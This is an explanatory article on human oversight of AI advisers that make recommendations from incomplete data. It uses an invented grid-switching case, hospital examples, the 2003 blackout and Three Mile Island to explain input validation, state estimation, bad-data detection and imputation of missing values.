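# Human oversight of AI advisers in high-stakes decisions made on incomplete data

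## AI advisers, their operators and incomplete data

An AI adviser is a computer system that gives a prediction, an alert or a recommendation to a person, who then decides whether to act on it. Such advisers are used in hospital wards, electricity control rooms, cockpits, emergency call centres and military headquarters. People there often have minutes to decide, and some of the data they want are missing, unreliable or out of date. Human oversight means watching the adviser and stepping in when a piece of its advice, or its record over time, gives reason to.

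### A switching decision with one substation silent

In an invented case, an alarm in a grid control room shows at 18:11, during a storm, that a transmission line is carrying more current than it safely can. The AI adviser recommends switching a second line out of service, which would push some of the power onto a route through a substation called Eastmoor. Eastmoor's telemetry (the measurements it sends automatically to the control room) stopped at 18:02, so the adviser has used the reading from that time. If demand around Eastmoor has risen since then, switching out the second line will move the overload somewhere else.

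The adviser is the software. The operator is the engineer on duty, who receives the recommendation and makes the decision. An overseer is anyone assigned to monitor the adviser and intervene, either in single cases or in response to its record over time. Here, the overseer is a senior engineer who reads the adviser's log each week and can withdraw it from service.

The operator can test the advice against readings from the station at the far end of the Eastmoor line, which is still reporting. The power arriving there should roughly match the power leaving Eastmoor. Comparing the advice with other evidence in this way is a check. If the operator then decides to keep the second line in service, that is an override.

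Time limits how much checking is possible. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues), written jointly by researchers and by grid, rail and air traffic organisations, uses the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still work. This is the deadline minus the action's lead time. Suppose protective equipment will disconnect the overloaded line at 18:25, and switching takes six minutes from order to effect. The last time to decide is then 18:19, eight minutes after the alarm. If Eastmoor's telemetry comes back at 18:20, it will be too late to inform this decision.

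### Four ways for data to be incomplete

| Kind | Meaning | In the control room | On a hospital ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | There is no value | Eastmoor sends nothing after 18:02 | The laboratory has not returned a blood test |
| Noisy | Random error separates the value from the true one | A flow reading jumps about from second to second | A loose sensor gives an erratic pulse |
| Stale | The value was once correct but no longer describes the present | The adviser uses the 18:02 reading at 18:11 | The latest blood pressure is two hours old |
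| Wrongly labelled | The value carries the wrong name, place, time, unit or category | After rewiring, one line's reading appears under its neighbour's name | One patient's result sits in another's record |

Urgency makes data more likely to be missing. The event that forces a decision often damages the measuring equipment too. For example, a storm that overloads a power line can also cut the data link to a substation. A patient who has just arrived in an emergency department has had few tests because nobody has had time to do them.

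Averaging several readings reduces random error, but collecting them takes time. If the errors are independent, the typical error of an average of *n* readings is that of a single reading divided by the square root of *n*, so halving the error takes four readings. An operator with a deadline may not be able to wait for four, and if the quantity is changing quickly, the average will be out of date.

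The same speed of change makes readings stale. A nine-minute-old measurement may be harmless on a quiet night but badly misleading while evening demand is climbing. Wrong labels come from haste, when people type quickly, connect equipment in temporary arrangements and don't recheck their work.

One data fault can turn into another before the operator sees it. Eastmoor's current reading is missing, but once the adviser fills the gap with the 18:02 figure, the operator sees an old number instead of an empty field. An empty field is at least easy to notice. The operator can recognise a stale value only by its timestamp, and a wrongly labelled one may look normal until somebody compares it with an independent source.

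### What human oversight consists of

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but demands for oversight usually don't specify what the overseers should do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks sufficiently. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign the job and train people for it, rather than count on somebody happening to notice a bad recommendation.

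Their framework separates the task from the oversight of the task. The task layer of the grid case contains the switching decision, the adviser, the operator and the control room's rules. Around it sits an oversight layer, with its own people, tools and procedures, which they divide into at least three parts:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs as they appear, and can halt, change or override them before harm occurs. The operator who refuses to switch the line is doing this.
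- Systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system behind them. The senior engineer might find that the advice gets worse whenever a substation falls silent, and then order a redesign of the adviser or a new control-room procedure.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer could require retraining after reports show that the adviser breaches an operating rule.

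One person can hold more than one of these roles. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides its wrong findings on particular scans and reports the pattern to those responsible for the system. This radiologist is both operator and overseer. Reporting is easy to neglect, but without it each override corrects only one case and the fault remains in the system.

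Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three things that oversight can achieve, in rising order of difficulty. The easiest is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In the grid case, the adviser would stop giving advice once Eastmoor stopped sending data, and the operator would work out the switching unaided. Error detection is harder because the adviser carries on, and the operator has to recognise when a recommendation is wrong. Synergy means rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice well enough that the person and system together do better than either alone. An operator who overrides everything would catch every error but would not achieve synergy, because the good advice would be rejected too.

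Incomplete data make both handover and error detection harder. An operator who takes over from the adviser must understand the present situation, but the failure that stopped the adviser may also have blanked the operator's screens. To detect an error, the operator needs a cue. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, a search for evidence of a problem among much that is normal, and note that it works less well when cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems". At Eastmoor the decisive cue is a timestamp, and if the display leaves it out, even an alert and sceptical engineer has little evidence that anything is wrong.

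An overseer who notices a problem must also be able to act on it. This requires authority, skill, a correct understanding of the situation and enough time to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real means to do so, it can create an illusion of control and make the individual overseer a convenient scapegoat afterwards.

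The framework is conceptual and has had limited testing so far. The group turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring example exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Finding such a risk on paper is useful, but it does not yet show that organisations that fill in the template will have fewer accidents.

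### Following the advice, and losing the skill to judge it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert, despite evidence to the contrary. An operator might switch the line on the adviser's recommendation even though the far-end reading contradicts it, or ignore a rising flow because no alert has sounded. Experimenters have studied both errors, and much of the design of human checks is meant to prevent them.

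Even operators who distrust the machine can lose the skills they need to oversee it. This idea comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process plants with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But people keep the skills for those duties only by doing the work that has been automated.

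Operators who only monitor an automated process lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, an expert can become more like a beginner, yet operators are asked to take over when the plant is already misbehaving and needs better control than usual. Their knowledge also fades, because people easily recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

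Operators also need time to learn the current state of a process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. An operator who must act at once has only "minimum information" to go on. The engineer in the Eastmoor case has eight minutes. If that engineer has spent the evening accepting recommendations without following the grid's movements, their understanding of the grid is as incomplete as the data on the screen.

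Asking operators to watch more closely also does little to help. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that people can maintain effective visual attention to a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings does not guarantee attention either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

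An organisation installs an automatic system because it decides better or faster than a person, then asks a person to confirm that it is deciding correctly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the operator cannot retrace the computation in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Good automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An adviser that fills Eastmoor's gap with a plausible number, without telling the operator, hides the fact that data is missing.

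Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and most of it concerns systems that act by themselves rather than give advice. The half-hour limit describes someone watching a quiet display, not an engineer who decides case after case. In the last part of the paper, which does cover advice, Bainbridge writes that people following instructions react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking the problem through. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. So operators lose practice if they simply accept the advice, but checking all of it may leave them less time than if they had worked alone.

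Bainbridge suggested that operators control the system by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

### Where advisers are in use

AI advice takes different forms in different sectors. A deterioration alert on a hospital ward turns vital signs and test results into a risk score and prompts staff to check the patient. In radiology, the tool in Gaube and colleagues' worked example marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. Process-plant software can flag a reaction that is departing from its expected course, and a cockpit system can advise a pilot to climb. In emergency dispatch, the adviser may prompt a call-taker to consider cardiac arrest. A military targeting system proposes targets to staff,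 who decide whether to strike. On the related subject of lethal autonomous weapons, Gaube and colleagues note that scholars have questioned whether human oversight is ethically defensible at all.

According to Mussi and colleagues, air traffic supervisors still decide alone when to split or merge sectors of airspace. The relevant information is scattered across several platforms, and they have no integrated tool to support them. Railways are exploring arrangements ranging from joint decisions with an AI assistant to fully automatic rescheduling. The same paper reports that grid engineers have limited access to automated assistants and mostly work out solutions by hand and test them in simulation.

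American grid operators' own accounts are consistent with this. ERCOT, which manages 90% of the Texas load, lists forecasting and spotting anomalies in market prices as current uses of machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It describes live recommendations to control-room staff as a possible use. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, already uses an AI tool to help review applications from new power plants. But its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, ruled out autonomous operation of the grid and called the operator's discretion "more important than ever".

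RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes how operators in the United States and elsewhere use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. It also reports that, in simulations, the performance of the whole grid began to slip as more operators gained AI, because those without it struggled to make sense of their neighbours' unexpected moves. The simulations suggest that an AI adviser can create uncertainty for people who never see its advice.

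The Dutch transmission operator TenneT has a working tool that comes close to the Eastmoor case. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how its first version recommends changes to the connections inside nine substations. It runs on the evening before the day being planned and takes about an hour. A fast approximate calculation screens the possible configurations, an optimiser builds them into schedules for the day, and the simulator that operators already use tests a shortlist of roughly 20 to 30. The operator makes the final choice and can correct for stale data using information that may not have been available when the calculation ran. TenneT's operators have an evening to do this, compared with eight minutes for the Eastmoor engineer.

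*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a study from Delft University of Technology, describes the first AI tools in grid control rooms as still in "assistance mode", supplying context and recommendations. Switzerland's grid operator, Swissgrid, has gone further. Swissgrid (2026) reports that its staff were at first sceptical of a tool for buying balancing power, the energy that keeps supply and demand equal from moment to moment. They hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Raising the usage rate became a goal of the project, and managers brought in interns to help, though a usage rate cannot show whether people were right to use the tool. Between January and May 2025 the team turned the tool into an autopilot that chooses and activates the power itself. Operators now regularly check and categorise its results, so they mainly oversee a system that has already acted rather than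 decide on each recommendation.

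## Checking the inputs before the adviser uses them

The Eastmoor adviser used a nine-minute-old reading because nothing checked the substation's data before the calculation. In input validation, software compares each incoming value with the range of possible values, earlier values and other measurements, and deals with suspect values before the adviser runs. The basic tests are older than AI advisers and suit any program that calculates from sensor data.

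### Five tests for an incoming value

A range test rejects any value outside set limits. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) gives the example of a negative voltage magnitude, which is impossible and so easy to remove. The test misses wrong values that look ordinary, so the 18:02 figure from Eastmoor would pass. If engineers base the limits on normal operation, the test will also reject true but abnormal readings in an emergency. Software can safely discard impossible values but should only flag unusual ones.

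A rate-of-change test compares a value with the one before it. If a patient's temperature appears to fall by four degrees in ten seconds, the probe has probably come loose. The test misses slow sensor drift because no single step is large. It can also reject real events, such as the sudden drop to zero in the flow on a power line when the line disconnects. A lower limit on change is also useful because most real measurements wobble slightly. A reading that stays exactly the same for several minutes may mean that the sensor or its data link has frozen.

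A time-stamp test rejects values older than a set age. A suitable age is the error that the decision can tolerate divided by the fastest likely rate of change. Suppose demand around Eastmoor can climb by 2 MW a minute and the switching decision can tolerate an error of 10 MW. A reading is then valid for five minutes, so the 18:02 value expired at 18:07, four minutes before the alarm. Software could detect the missing readings much sooner, because the units that collect a substation's readings typically transmit every one to four seconds, according to Netto, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) in *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids*. The test fails if a device along the route puts a new time stamp on an old value. Stored records also need the test because they go out of date without any sensor failing, as in the strike on Minab in Iran (see the section on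 assigning responsibility).

A redundancy test compares sensors that measure the same thing. If two meters on a line each have a standard deviation (typical error) of 2 MW, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 MW, so a gap of 10 MW is very unlikely to be chance. Comparing two meters doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but adding a third usually does. The test misses common-cause failures, in which one fault defeats two safeguards at once. For example, two meters calibrated against the same faulty reference can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

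The last test checks whether values measured in different places are physically consistent. Power flowing into a node of the grid must equal power flowing out, so readings that are plausible, recent and steady can still contradict each other. Fewer strict laws apply to hospital data, though diastolic blood pressure, for example, cannot exceed systolic. The test misses errors that happen to satisfy the law. It also needs a correct description of the system, because accurate readings will appear to break the law if the software has the wrong list of connected lines.

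### State estimation on a power grid

Grid operators combine redundant readings with physical laws in a procedure called state estimation. The state is the set of voltages across the network, which determines the flow on every line. A well-metered grid has more readings than are needed to calculate the state. The estimator finds the state that best fits all the readings, and those that fit badly are suspect.

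The usual method is weighted least squares. Suppose there are *m* readings and *n* unknowns in the state. For any candidate state, the network equations give the value that each meter should show, and the residual *r* is the actual reading minus that value. The estimator chooses the state that minimises

J = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter *i*. Dividing by σᵢ gives accurate meters more influence. If the equations are linear, the readings *z* equal H*x* plus errors, where *x* is the state and H is a matrix describing the network. Netto and colleagues derive the solution as x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z, with R holding the meters' error variances.

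Bad-data detection then takes three steps:

1. The chi-squared test shows whether something is wrong. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the minimised J follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, which is the number of spare readings. A J above, say, the 99th percentile suggests bad data.
2. The largest-normalised-residual test looks for the culprit. It divides each residual by that residual's own expected standard deviation. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) treats the reading with the largest result as suspect if it exceeds 3.
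3. The software removes the suspect and estimates again. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes repeating this until no residual exceeds the threshold.

For example, the meters at a power grid node might show 50 and 30 MW coming in on two lines and 62 MW leaving on the only outgoing line. Ignoring losses, 18 MW is missing. Each meter has a standard deviation of 2 MW, so the variance of the mismatch is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 and its standard deviation is √12, or 3.46 MW. The 18 MW mismatch is 5.2 times that. Normal meter error would produce a mismatch this large about twice in ten million readings, so a fault is certain enough to flag.

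Weighted least squares spreads the mismatch evenly and estimates the flows at 44, 24 and 68 MW. Each residual is 6 MW and J is 27, far above the 99% threshold of 6.6 for one spare reading. But all three normalised residuals equal 5.2, so the single balance equation cannot show which meter is wrong. *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (2012) uses the term "critical set" for a group of measurements in which operators can detect bad data but cannot identify the source.

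A fourth meter, at the far end of the outgoing line, can break the tie. The table shows the normalised residuals without that meter and with two possible readings from it.

| Meter | Reading | No far-end meter | Far end reads 79 MW | Far end reads 62 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First incoming line | 50 MW | 5.2 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Second incoming line | 30 MW | 5.2 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Outgoing line, near end | 62 MW | 5.2 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
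| Outgoing line, far end | as in heading | none | 4.3 | 2.3 |

If the far-end meter reads 79 MW, the near-end meter has the largest residual. Once the software removes the near-end reading, the other three agree to within 1 MW. Before the removal, the far-end meter's residual also exceeds 3, although that meter is sound, because one bad reading distorts the whole estimate. The software therefore removes one reading at a time and recalculates.

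### Errors that pass the residual tests

Some readings have no redundancy. If only one meter measures a flow and no equation links that flow to other readings, the estimator has to use the reading unchecked. The residual is always zero, whether the error is 5 MW or 500 MW. Netto and colleagues call such a measurement critical, because losing it would make part of the state impossible to calculate, and they write that a well-designed system should have none. But the equipment needed to avoid critical measurements can be expensive. They cite prices of $40,000 to $180,000 for one phasor measurement unit, a fast synchronised sensor. A 900-node grid would need at least 300 to calculate its state from these units alone, at a cost of $12 million to $54 million.

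An outage during an emergency removes some measurements and weakens the checks on those that remain. It can make a remaining measurement critical, meaning that no other data can be used to check it. When Eastmoor stops reporting, the reading from the far end of its line may become the only evidence of the flow there. That reading could have passed every test at 18:01, when there were other data to compare it with, and be untestable at 18:03.

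Errors that agree with each other are another problem, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose the true outgoing flow is 80 MW, but both meters on that line have the same scaling fault and read 62. The two accurate incoming meters now have the largest residuals, while the faulty pair falls below the threshold. If the software removes the first incoming meter, the remaining readings agree exactly. The estimator then puts 32 MW on a line that carries 50, and no residual reveals the error. With only three meters, two matching errors can go undetected even before any meter is removed. If the first incoming meter reads 32 instead of 50 and the outgoing meter reads 62 instead of 80, the readings still balance.

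Bad-data analysis can miss errors in redundant measurements, although Netto and colleagues write that it can always detect them. In *SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification*, Aghamolki, Miao and Fan (2018) simulated matching errors on a three-node network, and the largest-normalised-residual test detected neither. The test also failed at leverage points, which are measurements that influence the estimate so strongly that it follows their errors, leaving only a small residual. In one trial, the faulty power reading had a normalised residual of 1.7, while a voltage meter with no planted fault had one of 7.2. Deliberate attacks can exploit the same weakness, and *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* reports that residual tests cannot detect them efficiently.

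Aghamolki and colleagues proposed estimating a power network's state together with the large errors in its readings, assuming that only a few readings are bad. They tested this on simulated networks by corrupting a tenth of the power readings by 20%. With 118 nodes, their method cut the typical error in voltage angle by a factor of about 36 compared with the standard procedure, but took 45 seconds instead of 3.5. On a five-node network, it was less accurate than the standard procedure. The method also needs tuning. In one test, it found none of the planted errors when a setting was ten times larger than the one they preferred.

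### Two accidents with misleading inputs

Official investigations of a blackout and a nuclear accident describe what happens when such faults reach a control room. The blackout involved conventional grid software and the nuclear accident involved an indicator light. Although neither involved machine learning, an AI adviser using the same inputs would have started from the same errors.

On 14 August 2003, failures in northern Ohio grew into a blackout across part of North America. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* names computer failures and lines touching overgrown trees as the most important causes that afternoon. The regional coordinator, MISO, had a state estimator that should have helped give early warning. At about 12:15 it produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. The estimator's model still included a line that was out of service,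 because MISO had not yet linked that line's status to the model. An analyst corrected the status and had a good solution by 13:00. But he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

Staff noticed at about 14:40 that the automatic runs had stopped. They restarted them, but the estimator failed again. The Stuart–Atlanta line in a neighbouring area had also tripped, at 14:02, and the model still showed it in service. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but a MISO operator wrongly replied that it was in service. The engineer kept running the estimator with the wrong line status for about twenty minutes, until the operator phoned PJM, the coordinator for that area, and learned that the line was out. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the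 uncontrollable cascade began.

The Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy, the utility at the centre of the blackout, but that one line's outdated status kept MISO's estimator from working. A mismatch between the measurements and the model does not by itself show which is wrong. *pandapower* (2017), a paper on an open-source grid modelling tool, notes that a chi-squared test can flag either bad measurements or a network layout that doesn't fit them. Software that removes readings until the test passes may therefore discard sound measurements and keep an incorrect network layout.

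FirstEnergy's control room had a different fault. Its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and the system had no alarm to report that failure. When the main server failed at 14:41, the program moved to the backup server still stalled, and the backup failed thirteen minutes later in a common-cause failure. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but they did not ask the control room whether alarms were working. Wall charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value, and the Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed.

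Most of FirstEnergy's real-time data was still valid, and neighbouring organisations continued to receive it. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP called about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the call without investigating the discrepancy. NERC, the North American grid reliability body, found in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that more than 90 minutes passed before operators began to suspect the alarm software. They had taken the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy. A regular test signal, with a warning when it failed to arrive, would have shown them that the alarm system was not working.

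The indicator at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, failed in a way that none of the simple tests would catch. In March 1979 a relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the valve's light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close, not that the valve had closed. Operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications. According to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and in the first 100 minutes the reactor's cooling system lost more than a third of its capacity.

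The light's signal was current and within range, and it correctly reported the command. People read it as the valve's position, so the data was wrongly labelled. A second light wired to the same command would have agreed with the first. The remedy is to record what physically produces each input's value, and to measure the position itself where the decision depends on it. The operators needed other evidence, but the control room made it hard to use. The President's Commission found that more than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Several instruments also went off-scale because their designers had not built them to follow an accident.

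### What to do when an input fails

When an input fails a test, the system can mark it, replace it or block the advice. Marking keeps the value but shows the operator that it is suspect. For example, the system could label the Eastmoor figure "nine minutes old" and show it beside the recommendation. The operator then has to find time to interpret the warning. The adviser must receive the mark too, or it will treat the value as reliable.

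Substitution replaces a bad reading with another value. Software can use the state estimator's figure instead. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* describes another method, which subtracts the estimated error from the bad reading. The Task Force explains that when telemetry fails, operators can phone neighbouring control rooms and manually enter readings from the neighbours' instruments. The next section covers statistical replacement, or imputation. Whatever the method, the display should identify the value as a substitute.

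Blocking prevents the adviser from using bad data, but leaves the operator without advice. MISO, for example, was effectively without its estimator and the program that simulates further line failures for almost four hours. Blocking is appropriate when an input could reverse the recommendation and nobody can replace it in time. An organisation that blocks advice needs a fallback that works without the adviser, and somebody has to notice that the block is in place.

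All three responses do harm when the rejected value was correct. A false rejection discards real information, removes some of the redundancy that protects other readings and takes up the operator's time. The threshold sets the balance between false rejections and missed faults. Suppose the outgoing meter in the worked example reads 8 MW low, and the software tests the balance every five minutes, or 288 times a day:

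| Threshold, in standard deviations | Chance of catching the 8 MW fault in one test | False flags a day if all meters are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | about 1 |
| 2 | 62% | about 13 |

If the fault is present in only three of the day's 288 tests, about half of the flags at the higher threshold will be real, but only one in eight at the lower. Operators who find that seven flags in eight are false may start to ignore them all. Requiring two failures in a row at the lower threshold would reduce the false flags. If the random errors are independent from one test to the next, this rule gives false flags in about 0.2% of cases and catches a steady fault in 39%, both better than a single test at a threshold of 3. The wait for a second reading is trivial when readings arrive every few seconds, but not when a laboratory takes an hour to produce one.

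In December 2025, nine cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance covers AI in the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies warn that good, consistently formatted sensor data is hard to collect from scattered equipment, and that a model can only be as effective as its training data. They tell organisations to log an AI system's inputs and outputs, know how its false alarms compare with the base rate of real events, and set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.

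CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training the person receiving the advice to validate AI output with alternative sensors, and to know what to do when the output proves invalid. Their examples of alternative sensors are human senses, vibration or temperature sensors and voltage readings. The guidance gives no error rates or numerical limits, so each organisation has to work out its own from its equipment and decisions. It must also check that the alternative sensor is independent. If the adviser already uses that sensor, or if both readings pass through the same failed data link, a match between them adds little evidence. At Eastmoor, phoning somebody who can read the meter on site would be a better check than looking at a second screen showing the 18:02 value.

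## Producing advice when inputs are missing or noisy

Once the input tests have rejected the 18:02 reading from Eastmoor, the adviser is missing an input, and many prediction models cannot run without a value for every input. The designer can replace the missing value with an estimate (imputation), use a model that works without it, or have the adviser withhold its advice, which the next section covers. The right choice depends partly on why the value is missing.

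### Why a value is missing

Statisticians divide missing data into three types, according to what affects the chance of a gap. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, give a hospital example of each:

- Missing completely at random: the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient. A laboratory technician forgets to record a result.
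- Missing at random: the chance of a gap depends only on values that are in the record. Staff leave out a patient's height for reasons connected with weight and sex, and the record contains both.
- Missing not at random: the chance of a gap depends on something that is not in the record, often the missing value itself. A clinician expects a patient's lactate to be normal and so does not measure it. (Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.)

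Despite the name, gaps in data that are "missing at random" follow a pattern. The record contains whatever drives that pattern, so software can estimate the missing values from similar cases. When data are missing not at random, the cases with gaps differ from the rest in ways the record does not show, and nobody can rule this out from the recorded data alone. At Eastmoor, the storm that cut the data link may also have changed the load, so readings from evenings when the link was working may be a poor guide to this one.

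The fact that a value is missing can also be informative. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to try to predict who would be alive three years later. After they adjusted for age, sex and race, having a test on record, whatever its result, was associated with survival for 233 of 272 laboratory tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive.

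Agniel and colleagues compared how accurately a test's timing and its result predicted survival. Timing, meaning the hour, the weekday and the interval since the last test, was more accurate for 118 of the 174 tests. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am were alive three years later. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count were alive after three years. Doctors seldom order a blood count at 4 am unless they are worried about the patient, so the hour of the test is a sign of their concern.

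This is informative missingness, in which the absence of a value gives information about the outcome. Each of these models used only one test plus the patient's age, sex and race, so timing might add much less to an adviser that already has fifty other inputs. Informative missingness can also mislead researchers. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of intensive-care patients that researchers at first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced it at least partly to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

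### What changes when the adviser goes live

Much of the research on imputation concerns studies of past data, in which the researchers have everyone's outcomes and no deadline. An adviser in use has to predict an outcome that has not happened yet. Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* why this matters for the choice of method. Methods that fill a gap with random draws give unbiased results only if the outcome is used to estimate the missing value, while methods that insert a single fixed estimate do so only if the outcome is left out. A live system that uses random draws must therefore guess the outcome, use the guess to fill the gaps, and then predict the outcome from the completed data.

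The live system also has to handle one new case at a time. It should also cope with gaps in inputs that were always complete during development, according to *missForestPredict* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Much of the available software can do neither. According to Digitale and colleagues, most imputation packages cannot save a fitted model and apply it to new patients, and the widely used *mice*, which can, is too slow for real-time use because it refits part of the model at every call.

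Hospital computer systems also limit how missing values can be filled in. In *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024) worked with technical teams at several emergency departments. The teams found even fairly simple imputation formulas very hard to build into their record systems. Hospitals that impute values in live use have mostly settled for inserting an average.

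The meaning of a missing value can also change. Suppose a hospital starts to measure lactate in every emergency patient. Before the change, a missing result usually meant a clinician thought the patient was well. Afterwards, it means the laboratory is running late. An adviser that learned the old meaning will underestimate the risk of patients whose results are delayed, even though every value in the record is correct. Moving the adviser to another hospital can have the same effect. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* notes that test ordering varies with the physician, the resources available and even the local culture, so models that use missingness need checking in other parts of the world. The section on measuring performance in service covers refitting the model after such a change.

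### Filling the gap with an estimate

The simplest method is to carry the last value forward, which is how the Eastmoor adviser used the 18:02 reading. This needs almost no computing, but the value may be out of date, and an input that has never been measured stays missing.

Carrying values forward is safer on a hospital ward than it looks. Digitale and colleagues point out that clinicians who expect an important change will usually measure again if they can, so the lack of a new reading is mild evidence that the old one still holds. At Eastmoor, nobody decided that a new reading was unnecessary, so a good record for this method in hospitals is weak evidence of how well it would work in a control room.

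Mean imputation replaces a missing value with the average from the development data. Every patient without a temperature reading gets the same temperature, whatever the rest of the record shows. This method also makes patients look more alike than they are and weakens the relationships between variables.

Regression imputation estimates a missing value from the other values in the same record. During development, the designer fits and stores a formula for each input that predicts it from the others. When a value is missing in live use, the software puts the known values into that input's formula and inserts the result. If several values are missing, it can work through the formulas in a fixed order, using each estimate in the next formula. Statisticians call this imputation by fixed chained equations.

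Albu and colleagues built a version that replaces the formulas with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Their software first fills in missing values with averages, then improves each estimate over several passes through the variables. It stores every forest from every pass so it can repeat the same steps for a single new patient. In tests on eight simulated and eight public datasets, it was competitive with the alternatives and took little computing time.

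Multiple imputation accounts for uncertainty about a missing value by drawing several plausible values at random. The software fills in a copy of the record with each value, runs the prediction on every copy and averages the results. In live use, the standard procedure adds the new patient's record to the development dataset and fits everything again. Mi and colleagues note that this takes time and requires the hospital to keep the development data in secure storage.

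### One missing lactate result

An invented example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose an adviser calculates the risk that a patient will deteriorate as

risk = logistic(−4 + 1.2 × lactate)

where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The ward has set the adviser to raise an alert at 15%. Nobody has measured this patient's lactate. From the rest of the record, there is an 80% chance that it is 1, which is normal, and a 20% chance that it is 4.

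| What the adviser does | Calculation | Risk | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the normal value | logistic(−4 + 1.2 × 1) | 5.7% | No |
| Inserts the mean, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 | logistic(−4 + 1.2 × 1.6) | 11.1% | No |
| Averages the two possible risks | 0.8 × 5.7% + 0.2 × 69.0% | 18.4% | Yes |

If the formula and the 80–20 split are right, 18.4% is the correct answer, and about 184 of 1,000 such patients would deteriorate. Inserting the mean lactate of 1.6, which no patient in the example has, gives a lower figure because the logistic curve is not a straight line. The risk rises by 63 percentage points between a lactate of 1 and a lactate of 4, but most of the rise comes at the upper end, so a patient at 1.6 would still be fairly safe.

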